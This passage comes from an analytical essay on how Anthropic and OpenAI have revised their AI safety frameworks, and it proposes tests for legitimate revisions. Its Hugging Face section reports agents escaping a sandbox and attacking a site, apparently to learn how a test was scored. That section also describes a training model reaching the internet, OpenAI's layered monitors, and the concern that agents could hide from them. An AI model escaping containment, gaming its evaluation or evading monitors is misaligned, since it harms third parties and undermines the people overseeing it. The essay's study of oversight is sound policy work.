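| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the pledge to pause; adds Risk Reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold, and that the company may still pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
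| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Hard to classify |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the research threshold; shows fully unredacted reports to fewer employees; requires the company to disclose redactions | Mixed |

The trust in version 3.2 is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

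When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic explained that short intervals had pushed teams to test often rather than well, and that the extra days had produced better evaluations. The explanation is sensible and a three-day delay hardly matters, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient could have made the same change and given the same reason.

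Outsiders can tell the difference only if they can check whether the change brought the promised benefit. Anthropic admitted in the same review that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and counting the best answer. If the longer interval was meant to allow better tests, later reports should show that the tests now use these techniques. A developer that tests less often in order to test better should state in advance how readers can measure the improvement.

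Version 2.2 is harder to defend. In May 2025, Anthropic began to apply a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 and also narrowed the security part of that standard. The old text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons disaster would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get it through a jailbreak, a prompt anyone can use to defeat the safeguards, than from an employee who stole the model.

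Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that people disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's argument about threats may be correct, but it would have been just as correct six months earlier, and more convincing because the company was not yet about to apply the standard.

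### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this pledge but kept the safeguards already in place. Anthropic's best-known reason for removing it was competition, but it also had reasons that concern how to write a framework.

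It turned out to be hard to tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good argument that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had once imagined that the crossing would be obvious. He now doubts that a pause under this uncertainty would persuade governments or other companies to act, and expects it would look like a false alarm.

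A single company also could not meet some of the later requirements on its own. Anthropic cites a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need roughly this kind of protection within two years. Karnofsky believes the company could have provided it in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

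The third reason is that the pledge gave Anthropic an incentive to misjudge its own models. GovAI explains that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky concludes that a rigid commitment helps if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing later, and that staff may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He credits the old policy with one success, making models resistant to jailbreaks. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy. The next level of safeguards was so demanding and abstract that the same urgency never developed.

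Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argues that readers expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the commitment to pause, and that people had chosen jobs because of that commitment. The sharpest objection is that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, a pause always depended on whether the leadership thought it was a good idea.

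Karnofsky answers that people should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. GovAI found that the pledge had an exception in version 1.0, which allowed looser rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, the exception required only that another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

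Anthropic gave good reasons to redraw the thresholds, but weaker ones to drop the duty to stop. Risk managers often can't tell whether a risk exceeds the limit, and a rule about who bears the burden of proof deals with that. The company's real conclusion was that obeying the pledge might be a mistake. It may be right, but if so, the pledge protected nobody in the situation it was written for, and outsiders should discount similar pledges from other developers.

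Version 3.0 also made a less noticed change to the threshold for AI research. The old threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks from models with goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced it with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic had already done some of the required analysis in a report it voluntarily published on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it still raised the threshold when its models were close to the old one.

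Version 3.4 clarified that the new threshold is met only if the overall pace of progress rises. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, and that the tools brought it back to normal. AI would then have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasonably argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. Even with the clarification, the company reported crossing the threshold four months later.

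Anthropic has also shown that it can hold back without a pledge, by postponing its next training run from November to January when no rule required it to. But without a pledge, nobody could have held the company to the delay.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't rise, The Decoder reports. OpenAI also promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

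Anthropic's current policy works in the other direction. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it has built or is about to build, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delay its work until it has one or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its work if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay its work to do so.

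Both companies therefore need to know what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information. When it doesn't, the policy's default determines which safeguards apply. GovAI points out that under the old policy Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors had none. It now starts from a lower level and adds more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If a rival keeps its safeguards secret, Anthropic would keep its own strict safeguards under the old policy but wouldn't add them under the new one. OpenAI's clause keeps the stricter default, which makes it the better design, but OpenAI's own leaders decide when to use it.

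### Learning from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when agents running on it escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

OpenAI's framework left a gap by requiring safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI didn't give any model that rating until September. Monitoring might still have caught the escape, but it wasn't running on this model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A model's danger rating and the decision to monitor it both depend on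 an estimate of its abilities, so one underestimate can disable both protections.

*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of the work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then strengthened its containment. It also added controls during training to discourage deception and attempts to bypass safeguards.

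The new monitoring starts with classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full record and decide whether to call a person. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost, according to Constantin. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. This trigger is better than the old one because a model no longer needs a Critical rating to be monitored.

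To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

The replay shows that the new system would have detected this incident, which is the least it should do. OpenAI designed the monitor after studying the attack, so its success here may not carry over to other attacks. The agents in the recording also couldn't react to the monitor, whereas live agents might notice it and hide. A single replay doesn't measure false alarms either. If the system produced 100 of them a day, the real alert might have waited in a queue for most of those 30 hours.

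A later incident is better evidence because nobody had designed the system around it. In September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later (Business Today). Detection worked, though containment had failed again. OpenAI could learn more by replaying incidents that its engineers haven't studied, such as the ones Anthropic found in its own tests.

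OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. It still used the existing framework when it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September, and by early December it had apparently not published the new version. On 29 October it updated a different document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In November OpenAI described its staged safety reviews, so its practice has changed faster than its framework. Changing practice first is right in an emergency, but after several months outsiders can no longer tell which of the new practices are commitments and which are just what the company currently does.

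### Four tests for a legitimate revision

A revision loosens a framework if it permits something the old version prohibited or removes a check the old version required. A single update can loosen some rules and tighten others, and the developer should separate these changes so that the stricter rules can take effect immediately. Anthropic could have introduced its Risk Reports on the day it announced version 3.0 and put the removal of the pledge through a slower procedure.

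That procedure should start with the developer publishing the proposed change, for example 60 days before it takes effect, so staff, auditors and regulators can object before then. Anthropic's policy requires publication only on or before the effective date, so a change can take effect the day it is published.

The developer should also publish its reasons for a change, and state whether it has learned that the old rule didn't reduce risk or that the rule was too expensive. Either might justify a change, but they call for different evidence. Anthropic already has a version of this principle. It will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't reach them. In its reasons, the developer should compare the new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Eight revisions that each allow 10% more risk would together more than double it (1.1^8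 ≈ 2.1), even though each looks minor.

Someone who doesn't profit from the next release should have to approve any change that loosens a framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy already requires the trust's explicit approval of a Risk Report when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, and Anthropic could easily extend that requirement to any change that loosens the policy.

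Finally, a developer shouldn't loosen a rule for a model already under review, just as an exam board shouldn't lower the pass mark for papers it has already read. It may loosen the rule for later models.

| Change | Notice | Published reasons | Independent approval | Old rule kept for models under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-month interval (2.0) | None known | Yes | Board approves, trust only consulted | Unclear |
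| Anthropic's narrower security standard (2.2) | None known | Yes, briefly | Board approves, trust only consulted | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic's removal of the pledge (3.0) | None known | Yes, at length | Board approves, trust only consulted | No |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals (2025) | Public acknowledgement, but no set period | Partly promised | No, leadership decides | Not promised |

Anthropic explains its changes well, but it doesn't clearly pass any of the other tests. OpenAI did better on one point in September by applying the old Critical threshold to Astra instead of waiting for a new one.

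A change can fail these tests and still be right. GovAI reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it, partly because Risk Reports cover models that the company uses only internally. The tests reduce how often outsiders have to take a company's word that a change that suits the company is also safe for the public.

Like SB 53, these tests give developers a reason to promise less. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonourable. A framework can limit this problem by separating goals from commitments, as Anthropic's now does, and applying the tests only to the commitments.

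Sometimes a rule is plainly mistaken and waiting to revise it does harm. Suppose Heron's filter stops a hospital from repairing its own computers during an attack. The developer should be able to grant that hospital an exception the same night, with an end date and an outside review afterwards, without changing the rule for everyone else.

OpenAI's rewritten framework will need the same scrutiny when it appears. Readers should check whether it includes the monitoring requirement, which takes a good deal of computing power that the company could otherwise use for training. If the requirement is only in announcements, OpenAI could drop it without revising its framework.
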